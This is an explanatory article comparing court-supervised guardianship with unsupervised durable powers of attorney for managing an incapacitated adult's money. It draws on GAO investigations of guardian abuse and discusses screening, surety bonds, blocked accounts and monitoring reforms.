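# Court monitoring of guardians compared with unsupervised powers of attorney

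## Two ways to put someone in charge of another adult's money

Guardianship and the durable power of attorney are the two main legal arrangements in the United States for putting one person in charge of the money of an adult who can no longer manage it. In a guardianship, a judge finds the adult unable to make decisions, appoints a guardian to make them, and requires the guardian to report back to the court. A durable power of attorney is a private document that the adult, known as the principal, signs while still competent. It names someone to act for the principal and stays valid after the principal loses mental capacity. The person named is called an attorney-in-fact, or an "agent" in newer statutes, and need not be a lawyer.

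The most important difference in oversight is who initiates it. Under guardianship, a form of supervised delegation, an outside body is supposed to check the guardian whether or not anyone complains. A power of attorney is private delegation, and the agent is checked only if the principal or someone close to the principal asks.

State law governs both arrangements, and it varies. The closest thing to a national text is a set of model statutes from the Uniform Law Commission, a nonprofit body of lawyers, judges and legislative staff also known by the initials of its older name, NCCUSL. States may enact these models, amend them or ignore them. Nineteen states had adopted some version of the guardianship model when the commission published *The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2017), a summary of the model's latest revision. Terms vary too. Many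 states call a guardian who handles only money and property a conservator, while others use "guardian" for both roles. Older sources call the person under guardianship a "ward".

An invented case shows how the two routes work. Walter is an 81-year-old widower with dementia and $200,000 in savings. He has stopped opening his mail and has paid the same roofer twice. His daughter Carol wants to take over paying his bills.

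### Through the court

Suppose Walter signed no power of attorney while he was well, and Carol petitions a court to appoint a guardian. The National Association for Court Management's *Adult Guardianship Guide*, a manual for court staff, sets out what should follow. The court screens the petition, makes sure Walter receives notice, and appoints a lawyer for him. It may also send someone to see him and report to the judge. The judge then holds a hearing to decide whether Walter lacks capacity. A diagnosis of dementia does not prove that he does. Under the uniform acts, the test for taking over Walter's property is whether he is unable to manage it because he can no longer take in and evaluate information, or make or communicate decisions, even with technological help.

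If the judge finds that Walter lacks capacity, the judge also chooses the guardian, who may be a relative, another private individual, a professional, a public guardian or an agency. Suppose the judge chooses his daughter Carol, so that we can compare the two routes with the same person in charge. The court order sets her powers, and Walter generally loses whatever powers it gives her. A full guardianship removes nearly all of an adult's rights to decide about his own person and property, which is why the *Adult Guardianship Guide* treats it as a last resort and recommends limited orders fitted to what the person can still do. The Uniform Law Commission's 2017 act goes further and forbids a court to appoint a guardian where something less restrictive would work, such as an order authorising a single transaction. If Carol's order covers only money, Walter still decides where he lives and which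 doctor he sees, but not what happens to the $200,000.

Carol is now a fiduciary, so the law requires her to act for Walter's benefit and not her own. The law is less settled on how she should decide what benefits him. Under older law, guardians were supposed to pursue the person's best interest. The 1997 version of the uniform act kept that standard and added substituted judgment, which means deciding as the person would have decided. Frolik and Whitton, two law professors, argue that combining the two standards failed in practice to protect people's self-determination. The 2017 version gives more weight to the person's own views. A committee of the Kansas Judicial Council, which recommends that version in *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction Act* (2024), reads it as requiring both guardians and conservators to consider preferences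 the person has expressed, past or present. If Walter always gave $50 a month to his church, Carol should probably keep giving it.

Neither Walter nor Carol can end the arrangement alone. A separate uniform law on jurisdiction, which 46 states had adopted when the Kansas Judicial Council considered it, gives the appointing court exclusive authority over the case until the court closes it or the order expires. Walter or any other interested party may ask the judge to reconsider the appointment. The judge can narrow Carol's powers, replace her, or restore Walter's rights.

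### By a document signed in advance

Now suppose that at 72, in good health, Walter signed a durable power of attorney naming Carol. Under the common law, a power of attorney lapsed when the person who signed it lost capacity, just when he needed it. In 1954 Virginia became the first state to authorise a durable version, which remains in force after the signer loses capacity, according to *The Power of Attorney*, a chapter in a legal handbook. Other states followed, and the first uniform act was meant to give people an inexpensive way to have someone manage their property without going to court. Its successor, NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), makes every power of attorney durable unless the document states otherwise, on the assumption that most people want protection against needing a guardian.

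A power of attorney requires few formalities. Walter must sign it, and he would be wise to sign before a notary, since a notarised signature counts as genuine unless someone proves otherwise. Nobody checks whether Carol is suitable. Her authority begins when Walter signs unless he specifies a later start, so she could have been moving his money for nine years before anyone noticed his memory failing. He could instead have chosen a "springing" power, which takes effect only on some later event such as his incapacity. In a survey of lawyers that NCCUSL cites, 23 percent found that their clients preferred springing powers and 61 percent immediate ones. The drafters made immediate effect the default because they reasoned that anyone fit to hold the power later is fit to hold it now. That reasoning is fair about Carol's character but applies less well to her circumstances, which can change a good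 deal in nine years.

Walter chooses which powers to give Carol, and on the model form he does this by initialing subjects such as bank accounts, real estate and taxes. Some powers must be granted expressly because they could drain his savings or change his estate plan. These include making gifts from his money and changing who inherits an account. By default, an attorney-in-fact also may not use such powers to benefit herself, but this rule exempts the principal's ancestors, spouse and descendants, so it does not restrict Carol, who is Walter's descendant.

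Walter keeps all his legal rights when he signs the power of attorney. He can still write cheques, overrule Carol or revoke the document. Because of his illness, he eventually loses the capacity to revoke it, and no judge records when that happens.

On paper, Carol's duties are much like a guardian's. She must follow Walter's reasonable expectations as far as she knows them and otherwise act in his best interest, act in good faith, and stay within the powers he gave her. Walter cannot remove these three duties in the document. Others, including loyalty, ordinary care and record-keeping, apply unless he waives them. He can also excuse her in advance from liability, except for dishonesty, improper motive or reckless indifference to his interests. NCCUSL also departed from the traditional rule that an attorney-in-fact must act solely for the principal. Carol may benefit from her actions as long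 as she acts with care and in Walter's best interest. The drafters defended this as realistic because most attorneys-in-fact are relatives who own property jointly with the principal or expect to inherit from him. Carol may well inherit whatever part of the $200,000 she does not spend on her father's care. A court appointment would not remove that conflict of interest, but it would allow a judge to examine it.

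The power of attorney ends when Walter dies or revokes it, when the document says it does, or when Carol dies, resigns or loses capacity and the document names no successor. It does not expire simply because time has passed. If a judge later appoints a guardian for Walter's property, Carol must answer to that guardian as well as to Walter, but under the 2006 model her authority continues until the court limits, suspends or ends it. Walter can use the same document to nominate a guardian in case he later needs one, and people typically nominate the person they chose as attorney-in-fact.

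Nobody routinely checks how Carol manages the money. She files nothing with any public office, and she must show her records only if a court orders it or one of a few specified people or agencies asks. A wider group, including relatives and caregivers, may petition a court to review her conduct. Her bank has little reason to ask questions, because the model act protects a bank that accepts a notarised power in good faith and penalises most refusals.

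### Why a court's duty outlasts the hearing

A court that appoints a guardian takes on a duty to protect the adult, which it does not owe to the parties in an ordinary lawsuit. The legal basis is parens patriae (Latin for "parent of the country"), the state's duty to protect people who cannot protect themselves. Hurme and Wood (2002), in *Guardian Accountability Then and Now*, call it the main justification for curtailing an adult's civil rights. Protection is the reason for taking Walter's rights away, so a court that takes them and then stops protecting him has failed in part of its duty. A Maryland judge said in 1979 that "the court is the guardian" and that the person with that title is merely its agent or arm. On this view, misconduct by Carol would be partly the court's failure.

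The duty also has a practical basis. As Hurme and Robinson (2022) point out in *What's Working in Guardianship Monitoring*, Walter still has the condition that brought him to court, and after the hearing he has a second, legal disability. The court cannot assume that Carol knows how to find the services he needs or that she will spend his money only in his interest. The arrangement may also run for years, or for decades when the person is a young adult with an intellectual disability.

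### Courts built to close files

In most civil courts, the judge decides a dispute between two sides and the file closes. If the loser does not comply, the winner can come back and complain. But in a guardianship, a bad guardian harms someone the judge has just found unable to manage his own affairs, and that person may not be able to come back to court.

The lawyer who represented the adult at the hearing often leaves the case once a guardian is appointed. Hurme and Robinson report a 2020 survey with 544 responses from guardians, judges and court officials in 46 states and the District of Columbia. Forty percent said the court dismisses the lawyer after the appointment, and only 8.5 percent said the lawyer routinely stays involved. The survey went out through guardianship mailing lists, so it reached people already interested in the subject rather than a random sample of courts. Still, less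 interested courts are unlikely to keep the lawyers on more often.

Court administration also discourages monitoring. Administrators often judge a court by how quickly it disposes of cases, so a file that stays open for years looks like poor performance. That gives the court a reason to mark Walter's case closed once Carol has her order, although the guardianship has barely begun. But if the court leaves every file open, staff can't tell the petitions awaiting a decision from the guardianships awaiting a review. Hurme and Robinson favour a separate status for cases that a judge has decided but must review later. Specialisation would help, but only seventeen states have dedicated probate courts. In many other places, the judge who oversees Carol may also hear divorces and criminal trials.

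Part of the mismatch came from a choice made in drafting the Uniform Probate Code, a model law mainly about dead people's estates. In the 1960s its supporters promoted it to the states as a way to get judges out of the daily running of estates. Its drafters wanted a court to be "wholly passive until some interested person invokes its power". This makes sense for a dead person's estate, because the living heirs and creditors have every reason to speak up if the executor cheats them. But the 1969 Code also contained the first uniform law on guardianship, and the drafters gave no official explanation for including it. One later suggestion is that guardianship seemed to fit because probate courts already handled it and a guardian's work resembles an executor's.

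Under the original Code, as Hurme and Wood describe it, a court-appointed conservator had to account to the court only on resigning or being removed. Carol could have managed the $200,000 for the rest of Walter's life without showing a judge a bank statement. The court would have supervised her about as little as it would an attorney-in-fact, but Walter would not have chosen her and would have lost his rights as well.

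Legislatures have since moved far from the passive model. Hurme and Wood cite a 1979 count of ten states with statutory reporting requirements; by 2000 every state except Massachusetts required periodic accounts. The *Maine Revised Statutes* now require the court to set up monitoring procedures and to review each conservator's plan and report at least once a year. Washington has a similar provision, but any requirement to establish a monitoring programme is "subject to appropriation" (Washington State Legislature, 2023), so it depends on whether lawmakers fund it.

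### The steps of monitoring

States differ in which steps they require and how often. A court that used all of them would take them in roughly this order:

1. Screening comes before the appointment, when the court looks into the proposed guardian's background.
2. The guardian then buys a surety bond, an insurer's guarantee to repay the estate, up to a limit, if the guardian causes a loss.
3. Soon after the appointment the guardian files an inventory of what the person owns, which in Walter's case would start with the $200,000.
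4. The guardian then files an accounting, usually every year according to the National Center for State Courts' *Accounting Protocol*, showing money received, money spent and assets left.
5. In the review, a judge, clerk or auditor reads the accounting, compares it with the inventory and questions whatever does not add up.
6. A court visitor goes to see the person under guardianship and reports back on how he is living.
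7. If something is wrong, the judge can impose a sanction, from withholding the guardian's fees to ordering repayment or removing the guardian.

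## What federal investigators found about abuse by guardians

The most detailed public record of theft by guardians comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress. The federal government does not regulate guardianship, so GAO can report on what state courts do but cannot make them change. The Senate's Special Committee on Aging has several times asked GAO to investigate.

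For *Guardianships* (2004), GAO surveyed courts in California, Florida and New York, the states with the largest elderly populations, and asked how many adults each court had under guardianship. Of the courts that replied, only 10 of 42 in California and 11 of 55 in Florida gave a number. Without one, a court can't know how many annual accountings it should receive from guardians. California's courts reported a combined 50,786 filings for one fiscal year, but that figure included trusts and dead people's estates as well as guardianships.

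### Allegations in 45 states, proof in 20 cases

Some years later the committee asked whether abuse by guardians was widespread. GAO investigated for about a year and reported its findings in *Guardianships* (2010). Investigators began by looking for allegations, interviewing state investigators, lawyers, advocates and family groups, and searching court records and legal databases. They found hundreds of allegations, mostly of financial exploitation but also of physical abuse and neglect, from 45 states and the District of Columbia between 1990 and 2010.

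Investigators did not check whether these allegations were true. We also can't learn much from the number of allegations, because it depended on who happened to keep a list. For example, one lawyer who belonged to the National Guardianship Association supplied information on more than 300 alleged cases. GAO could not find any public or private organisation that systematically tracked such allegations.

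For firmer evidence, investigators selected 20 closed cases from 15 states and the District of Columbia in which a court or official body had found someone guilty or liable within the previous 15 years. They favoured cases involving professional guardians, agencies with many clients and relatives who had caused large losses, and also considered location, the number of victims and whether federal money was involved. In these cases, guardians stole or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people.

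Two cases account for much of those totals. An accountant in Colorado took $2 million of the money, and an agency in Alaska had at least 78 of the victims. GAO lists no stolen money in another case, in which an agency in Washington State repeatedly failed to file reports and once let two years pass before the court learned that a client had died.

GAO found that in 6 of the 20 cases, the court failed to screen the guardian properly and appointed someone with a criminal conviction or serious financial problems. In 12, the court failed to oversee the guardian after the appointment. In 11, courts and federal benefit agencies did not communicate effectively, or at all, about the abuse. Some cases involved more than one of these failures.

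Poor communication between courts and federal agencies matters because a guardian may also control the person's federal benefits. Agencies such as the Social Security Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs can appoint a "representative payee" to receive the benefits of someone who cannot manage them. The payee may be the person's guardian, but the agency makes that appointment separately, so a guardian removed by a court can keep receiving the benefits. In the District of Columbia, a guardian remained a victim's payee for four years after the court learned that the guardian's secretary had been stealing. In North Carolina, a lawyer took $332,730 from one veteran over 14 years. Veterans Affairs suspended him as payee when he missed two years of accountings, then reinstated him once he filed them, but never told the local court.

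### Where a check should have worked

The individual files are more useful than the tallies, because they show which step of monitoring might have stopped the loss.

In the Colorado case, the victim was a 101-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. Her guardian, a certified public accountant, moved $1 million of her money to his company, bought an athletic club specialising in handball, and made improper or bogus loans of almost another $1 million to family and friends. For three years he filed none of the interim reports that should have told the court what fees he was charging her. Noticing a missing report takes no accounting skill, but according to GAO, the court's examiners made no enquiries and told her relatives that they had neither the time nor the knowledge to deal with the case. The family mortgaged her house to pay her bills, including $6,000 a month for the nursing home.

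The reports might not have exposed him, because he could have filed false ones, as the North Carolina lawyer did when he certified a bank balance of $356,142 in an account that held $21,792. But a false balance is easy to catch if the court asks for the bank statement. In an Arizona case, by contrast, the court received evidence of the misuse. A niece used her aunt's money for loans and unauthorised gifts to her own children, and her lawyer documented the transactions in two annual accountings filed with the court. The lawyer neither stopped her nor alerted anyone, so the accountings could help only if somebody read them.

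The Washington State case involved a certified professional guardian. She had passed a criminal background check, but the court ran no credit check and missed $87,000 in tax liens, which are claims the government registers against people who owe tax. A month after her appointment, the federal government filed another lien for $31,000, and the court let her continue. She hid one client's will and filed motions against his written wishes, which earned her $20,000 in legal fees. A lawyer appointed by the court found that she had not visited another client for eight months and was nine months late with his inventory and care plan. The monitoring did find problems, but the consequence in each case was a disciplinary letter. When GAO published its findings, she was still guardian for 86 adults and representative payee for dozens of federal beneficiaries.

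In December 1996, an Alaska court sent a visitor to examine how a private guardianship company had handled a mentally ill veteran's $90,000 inheritance, which was already gone. She found that the company had bought services for him at a rate 1,500 percent higher than necessary and had let several staff charge for the same work. The court eventually moved the veteran to a public guardian, but the company continued to work for other clients. A bankruptcy trustee later estimated that its managers had stolen or mismanaged $454,416 belonging to those clients between about 1998 and 2002, and nobody faced criminal charges.

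In Missouri, a taxi driver with convictions for armed robbery and other crimes befriended a passenger, a retired antiques dealer with Alzheimer's disease, and took more than $640,000 from him, spending some of it on a Hummer. Police acting on a tip found the man in the driver's filthy basement, dehydrated and confused. He died 12 days later at the age of 87. The case appears to be the clearest screening failure of all, because any background check would have revealed the robbery conviction.

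GAO describes the driver as the man's guardian and conservator, but law enforcement officials told its investigators that no probate hearing took place, so a court may never have been involved. With lawyers' help, the driver gained control through documents that the old man appeared to sign, though the federal prosecutor doubted that many of the signatures were genuine. In practice, this was much closer to a power of attorney than to a guardianship. It ended when someone noticed and told the authorities, which is usually what has to happen when private delegation goes wrong. The case is therefore weak evidence about court supervision, but somewhat better evidence of what can happen without it.

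### What the victims got back

Eight of the 20 cases ended with someone sentenced to prison or jail, but far fewer ended with the guardian returning the money. The table lists some of the larger repayment orders, and two in which an insurer paid, based on what GAO could establish by the first half of 2010.

| Guardian | Amount owed | Amount repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant, Colorado | more than $2.5 million | $4,366 |
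| Taxi driver, Missouri | $640,820 | nothing |
| Social worker and his wife, Kansas | $534,806 | about $170,000, nearly all from their seized property |
| Lawyer, North Carolina | $467,000 | $3,112 |
| Lawyer, New York | $403,149 | nothing |
| Son, Texas | more than $272,800 | $17,689 |
| Niece, Arizona | $235,561 | all of it, $190,000 by her insurer |
| Guardian, Alabama | $61,472 | all of it, by the insurer |

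About five years after his conviction, the Colorado accountant, who was sentenced to 12 years in prison, had paid $4,366. The Kansas wife earned $51 towards her share by making licence plates in prison. There were exceptions, such as an accountant in Iowa who repaid what he took. But whether victims recovered the money depended mostly on the guardian having a surety bond. Insurers covered most or all of the original loss in five of the 20 cases.

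### Two applicants who did not exist

The third part of the 2010 investigation tested how states screened guardians. Thirteen states then certified guardians, usually professional ones. Investigators invented two applicants and sought certification for them in Illinois, Nevada, New York and North Carolina. One had $30,000 of debt, a repossessed car and a credit score of 528. The other used a dead person's Social Security number.

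Both invented applicants met the certification requirements in all four states. Illinois and Nevada required a national exam, North Carolina required a state exam, and New York required a one-day course with no test. The investigators studied for the exams, so they did know the rules, but nobody established who the applicants were. One claimed a law degree, and the other claimed three years at a guardianship firm that did not exist. Exam supervisors who asked for identification accepted fake Virginia driving licences. New York's court system listed both applicants on its website as eligible for appointment, and North Carolina's guardianship association sent them badges.

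The result is striking but limited. GAO picked these states because it expected their checks to be weak, as they did not require fingerprints or several days of training. No judge appointed either applicant, so neither impostor gained control of anyone's money. But the courts might not have caught them either. Officials in Illinois and Nevada said their courts did not generally run criminal background checks on guardians. New York law barred people with felony convictions, but its courts relied on applicants to disclose them. Certification programmes also generally exempted relatives, so Walter's daughter Carol might not have needed certification at all.

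### The follow-up reports

GAO's *Incapacitated Adults* (July 2011) described the requirements for state courts and federal agencies. Only 13 states required criminal background checks on all potential guardians. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September, also titled *Incapacitated Adults*, Brown (2011) added that nine states barred convicted felons from serving. GAO took these counts from a compilation of state laws by AARP, the lobby group for older Americans, and did not check whether courts followed the laws.

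The first of GAO's two recommendations was that the Social Security Administration find a way to tell state courts, on request, about beneficiaries and their payees, if necessary by asking Congress to change the law. A judge could then learn that a proposed guardian had already misused someone's benefits. Social Security refused, citing the Privacy Act. It also said that informing state courts was outside its mission and that guardians served as payees in only 1 percent of its cases. But Social Security had about 6.9 million beneficiaries with payees in 2003, so 1 percent would be nearly 70,000 people. GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

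The second recommendation was that the health department consider funding pilot projects to find out which monitoring practices work, what they cost and whether courts could manage them. GAO counts it as implemented, citing seven grants in 2013 that helped states expand legal services for older people and included cooperation with courts on guardianship. That seems generous, because nothing in GAO's description of the grants amounts to a test of a monitoring practice.

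By 2016 the committee was again asking whether abuse by guardians was widespread. GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) concluded that the extent was unknown. Court officials in six selected states could not give exact numbers of older adults with guardians, and none of the states appeared to track abuse by guardians consistently. One reason, according to Larin's accompanying testimony, also titled *Elder Abuse* (2016), is that courts rarely label a case as elder abuse. They record it as theft, assault or battery, so finding the cases that involve a guardian would mean reading through a large volume of files by hand.

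Investigators again described closed cases instead of giving statistics, this time eight from the previous five years. All eight involved money, and two also involved neglect. Six concerned professional guardians. One of them, in Oregon, mistreated or stole from 26 people, partly by intercepting cheques meant for their care providers. In Virginia, a guardian's assistant stole more than $100,000 from a client. The guardian discovered that she was stealing but let her keep her access to the accounts because of their personal relationship, then tried to hide how much she had taken.

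A prosecutor told investigators that most exploitation by professional guardians consists of overcharging for services that the person did not need or never received. This is one prosecutor's impression, but if it is right, collections of criminal convictions give a misleading picture of the problem, because overbilling is much harder to prosecute than cheque forgery. One guardian in the 2004 report visited a nursing home resident in New York on her birthday with an employee of the guardian's law firm, brought her a cake and flowers, and billed her $850 for the visit.

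### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Estimating how likely a guardian is to steal from the person in their care requires the number of people whose guardians stole from them over some period and the number of people under guardianship in that period. Nobody has either figure for the United States.

The usual estimate of open guardianship cases is 1.3 million, which the National Center for State Courts extrapolated from the reports of selected states. Dividing GAO's 158 victims by 1.3 million gives about one in 8,200, but this is not a usable rate of abuse because the 158 come only from the 20 cases that investigators chose to study. The count leaves out victims in other cases that ended in a finding of guilt or liability, and victims of thefts that never led to one.

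Oversight failed in 12 of the 20 cases, but that figure doesn't show how often courts neglect oversight or whether neglect leads to theft, because investigators started from cases in which something had gone wrong. To find out whether poor oversight makes theft more likely, they would also have needed to count how often courts neglected guardianships in which nothing went wrong. If courts ignore missing accountings in 60 percent of all their files, a random sample of 20 would include about 12 such files.

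The selection of cases also distorts the picture in opposite directions, and the effects do not neatly cancel out. It omits thefts that nobody discovered or that never led to a formal finding. The Kansas couple abused the residents of their group home for almost two decades, until children on a passing school bus saw residents working naked on the farm. The sentencing judge said he was convinced that the home would otherwise still have been in business. In California, two employees of a county's public guardian office stole from 20 clients, and nobody audited the accounts of the hundreds of other clients. These examples suggest that the known cases understate the problem. But the selection also omits successful supervision. A study that favours large losses is unlikely to include a guardian caught by a court after stealing $500, and when a guardian behaves because someone reads the accounts,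 there is no case to include.

Hand-picked cases can prove that a failure of oversight is possible, and one good case is enough to show that a court appointment does not by itself guarantee supervision. A court left an accountant unsupervised with $2 million while his reports were missing. Certifying bodies accepted a dead person's Social Security number.

### What states are able to count

In 2021 two senators asked the Departments of Justice and Health and Human Services what they were doing to collect data on abuse by guardians. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, commissioned a study in response. For *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud*, Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023) reviewed nearly four decades of literature, interviewed experts in state court administration and surveyed their offices nationally.

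Courts had made some progress since the 2004 survey. Respondents from at least 14 states said their court systems could readily count their guardianship cases. Many could also report whether guardians had filed their inventories and accountings on time. But none of the state experts could collect figures on confirmed abuse. Most courts could not readily total the complaints they had received, the guardians they had removed for misconduct or the guardians who had faced prosecution. This information was often "trapped" in individual case files, which staff would have had to open one by one.

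Even a well-funded court would have to define abuse before counting it. Teaster and colleagues distinguish among crimes, which state statutes define, abuse that adult protective services (the state agencies that investigate the mistreatment of vulnerable adults) confirm under their own definitions, and misconduct such as failing to file a report. GAO's 20 cases include some of each. A state would report far more abuse if it counted late accountings than if it counted only convictions.

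In 2016, GAO had some hope for a new federal database, the National Adult Maltreatment Reporting System, which gathers data from adult protective services and could in principle record whether the abuser was the victim's guardian. Every state now takes part, but Teaster and colleagues found that the database still could not capture abuse by guardians. Federal officials had acknowledged that the data were least complete on who committed the abuse.

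GAO's cases lean towards professional guardians because investigators looked for them, but some of the state officials interviewed for the study said that most of the potential fraud they investigated involved family guardians. The researchers also reviewed more than a decade of media accounts and concluded that financial exploitation was more likely to occur through the misuse of a power of attorney, usually by relatives or caregivers who were not guardians. This is the closest the federal work comes to comparing the two arrangements, but it should be treated with caution because journalists choose their stories at least as selectively as GAO chose its cases. Powers of attorney may also be more common than guardianships, in which case they would lead to more theft even if each one were as safe as a guardianship.

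Some states have begun to collect better data. In 2025 OPPAGA, the research office of Florida's legislature, analysed a new statewide guardianship database. Most guardians in the data had 10 or fewer cases, but 40 percent of the people under guardianship had a guardian with more than 30. One professional guardian had 275. The figures measure workload, not abuse, and the data were hard to clean, but they could help a court decide whose accounts to read first.

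### Was GAO too cautious?

The Senate committee has held hearings on the subject since 2016, in April 2018 and March 2023. At the 2018 hearing, the chair described a Nevada guardian whom a grand jury had indicted on more than 200 felony charges. In May 2023, the committee's two senior members wrote to GAO to ask how many guardianships were active, how accurate the existing estimates were, and whether the federal database could identify abuse by guardians (Casey and Braun, 2023). Kornicki (2026) says in *Court-appointed guardianship abuse was found wherever the GAO looked* that no report had followed by November 2026.

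Marian Kornicki, who writes for a coalition of victims and families that wants guardianship abolished, complains that GAO "resisted drawing the obvious conclusion". Investigators found hundreds of allegations across 45 states and saw fictitious applicants pass the checks, but said they could not tell whether abuse was widespread. She also objects that GAO interviewed officials and lawyers who work within the system, and that the closed cases it examined had to have ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, although in her view the authorities rarely investigate guardians.

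This method misses a great deal of abuse, so the true number is hard to know, though it isn't necessarily large. Allegations from 45 states show that complaints are geographically widespread, not that they are frequent. A few hundred unverified allegations over 20 years, in a system with perhaps 1.3 million open cases, are equally consistent with abuse that is rare and abuse that is common but almost never comes to light. GAO therefore could not tell the committee whether abuse by guardians was widespread.

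Kornicki's better argument is that if theft is easy, and some people are proven to have taken the opportunity, the government should act without waiting for proof of thousands of cases. That is a sensible argument for cheap precautions, such as checking whether an accountant's reports are three years late, which can be justified without knowing the national rate of theft. It is less convincing for expensive precautions, or for her proposal to abolish guardianship, because those depend on how much harm there is and on what would happen to people like Walter instead.

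GAO is more open to criticism for making no recommendations in 2016. In 2004 it had recommended that the health department support efforts to compile national data on abuse of people with and without guardians, and twelve years later it found that the data still did not exist.

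## Screening guardians and insuring against loss

Some of the guardians in GAO's cases had criminal convictions or financial problems on record when a court appointed them. Checking those records beforehand is among the cheapest protections a court can offer. If doubts remain, the judge can require a guarantee against loss or block the guardian's access to most of the money.

### What each check can reveal

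A criminal record check finds convictions, and sometimes pending charges, in the databases the court searches. A search of one state's records misses convictions in other states, and a search by name misses applicants who give a false name, so fingerprints are better. GAO's fictitious applicants qualified for certification in four states, which shows that a check is of little use unless someone first verifies the applicant's identity. Even a thorough search finds only people the authorities have caught, so it would miss Carol if she had once stolen from an aunt and the family had kept quiet about it.

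A credit report shows debts, missed payments and bankruptcies. It may suggest that a guardian has a motive to steal, or that she manages her own money badly. The three main American credit bureaus dropped tax liens from their reports in 2018, so a court would now have to search public lien records to find debts like the Washington State guardian's unpaid taxes.

Credit reports are also harder to interpret than convictions. Many honest people have debts, and a judge who rejected all of them would turn away many suitable relatives. Bad credit is probably a better reason to add safeguards than to refuse the appointment. The *Adult Guardianship Guide* similarly points court staff to a protocol that alerts them to risk factors early enough to plan for them.

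The Uniform Law Commission's 2017 act takes a cheaper approach: a proposed guardian must tell the court about any bankruptcy, felony conviction or crime involving dishonesty or violence before accepting an appointment. This helps the court screen honest applicants, and a lie gives the judge a clear ground for removing the guardian later. But it does little to stop a determined thief unless somebody checks the answers.

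### Who needs a certificate

States that certify or license professional guardians often exempt relatives by setting a minimum number of clients. In Pennsylvania, an individual needs certification only before accepting a third active guardianship and may ask the court to accept equivalent credentials instead, according to JD Supra's *Major Guardianship Reform in Pennsylvania Strengthens Due Process and Oversight*.

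California's licensing rules also cover attorneys-in-fact and trustees. According to the California State Assembly's *Professional Fiduciaries Bureau Background Paper* (2023), a conservator needs no licence while serving only one person, but an attorney-in-fact or a trustee needs none while serving up to three. The exemption is wider for attorneys-in-fact, even though no court routinely supervises them. Carol, who acts only for her father, would need no licence in either role.

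These exemptions cover nearly all guardians. The Office of Elder Justice in the Courts' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 21,407 family or lay guardians in Pennsylvania and only 348 professional guardians and agencies. One professional may serve dozens of people, so the share of people under guardianship whom certification protects is larger than the share of guardians who are professionals.

The case for excusing relatives from the exam is much stronger than the case for excusing them from the criminal record check. An exam and a fee might deter a relative like Carol, and Walter could end up with a stranger who charges by the hour. A record check takes far less of her time than an exam, and some state officials say that most of the potential fraud they investigate involves family guardians.

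### How a surety bond works

Unlike a household insurer, a company that issues a surety bond expects the guardian who caused the loss to repay whatever it pays out. It therefore has reason to examine the guardian's finances first, and it may refuse to issue the bond. Requiring a bond thus gives the court a second credit check on the guardian.

The judge first sets the amount of the bond. In Texas it is roughly a year's income plus the value of the person's personal property (everything except land and buildings). If Walter has $200,000 in savings and receives $24,000 a year from his pension and interest, the bond is $224,000.

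Carol then applies to an insurer, which charges a premium every year until the court releases her. The premium usually comes out of Walter's money, as a cost of managing his estate. Rates vary with the insurer, the size of the bond and the guardian's credit. At an illustrative rate of 0.5 percent, Walter would pay $1,120 a year. At 1 percent he would pay $2,240 a year, which over ten years would add up to more than a tenth of his savings. The judge can lower the bond amount as Carol spends the money on his care.

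If Carol moves $60,000 into her own account, nothing happens until somebody notices, because the insurer does not watch the account. Under the 2017 uniform act, a replacement guardian or anyone else affected can then bring a claim. The judge works out what Carol owes. She and the insurer are each liable for the whole sum, so Walter's estate can collect from the insurer without waiting for her to pay. The insurer then seeks repayment from Carol.

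The guarantee doesn't cover some losses. If Walter also owns the house that the roofer worked on, the Texas formula leaves it out. If Carol sells it for $300,000, the estate will hold far more cash than the bond covers until the judge raises the amount. Delay can also defeat a claim, because the 2017 act bars claims against the insurer once it is too late to bring them against the guardian. When a judge approves an accounting after notice and a hearing, the approval generally settles the guardian's liability for whatever the accounting adequately disclosed. A judge who approves accountings without reading them may therefore also weaken the bond.

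Judges can waive the bond, typically because the estate is small or the guardian is a relative. The 2017 act allows this only if the judge finds that neither a bond nor another safeguard is necessary, and it generally forbids waivers for paid professionals. Without a bond or another safeguard, Walter can recover only what Carol still has. In GAO's cases, guardians often had very little left.

The hardest case is a relative whom no insurer will cover. Suppose Carol's credit is too poor for her to get a bond. Waiving the requirement would let her serve as guardian, but it would remove the guarantee from an estate that particularly needs it. The judge can instead restrict her access to most of the money.

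### Blocked accounts

A bank may not release money from a blocked account without a court order. Carol would deposit the savings, give the bank a copy of the judge's order, and file the bank's written confirmation with the court. The confirmation is important because the order can't prevent withdrawals if the bank never receives it.

Blocking an account also makes the bond cheaper. The 2017 act subtracts from the bond amount the value of any property that the guardian cannot remove without a court order. If the judge blocks $170,000 and leaves Carol $30,000 for bills, the bond only has to cover the $30,000 and the year's income of $24,000, for a total of $54,000. At the same 0.5 percent rate, the premium falls from $1,120 to $270.

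The block can prevent a theft, while the bond compensates Walter only after someone discovers one. But the block also means Carol needs a judge's permission whenever she runs short. If Walter moves to a nursing home that charges $6,000 a month and his income is $2,000 a month, her $30,000 lasts seven and a half months. She must then petition for more, perhaps paying a lawyer from the same savings. A block therefore suits money that will sit untouched for years better than money that pays for daily care. The block also relies on the judge to question each request.

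### Checks that continue after the appointment

A background check covers a guardian's record only up to the day of the check, but the guardian may serve for ten years. Courts have traditionally asked guardians to report any later arrests themselves, usually in the annual filing.

Pennsylvania has largely replaced that method with an automatic search. Its Guardianship Tracking System, which dates from 2018, is a statewide database of guardians and their cases. Since July 2025 it has regularly checked those guardians against the state's court records. The matching is fairly reliable because guardians must supply their date of birth, Social Security number and driving licence number. When the system finds a match, it alerts every county where that guardian has an active case, and staff there decide what to do.

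The search covers criminal charges, civil suits, landlord-tenant disputes, and certain protective proceedings, such as those over abuse of an older person. Some of these cases are weak evidence of dishonesty. If Carol's landlord sues her for unpaid rent, the suit might be an early sign of financial trouble, or the landlord might be in the wrong. The state's Office of Elder Justice in the Courts reviews every alert and works with the counties on the response, which should help separate serious alerts from the rest.

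In the courts' own newsletter, the Pennsylvania Judicial System (2026) reports that the alerts have identified "hundreds of guardians" involved in court matters, and that in several cases judges quickly appointed a replacement. The article, which announces an award for the project, does not say how many alerts were serious or mistaken, or whether any replaced guardian had taken money. Still, even a few justified removals would make the search worthwhile, because it needs no new paperwork once guardians have supplied their details.

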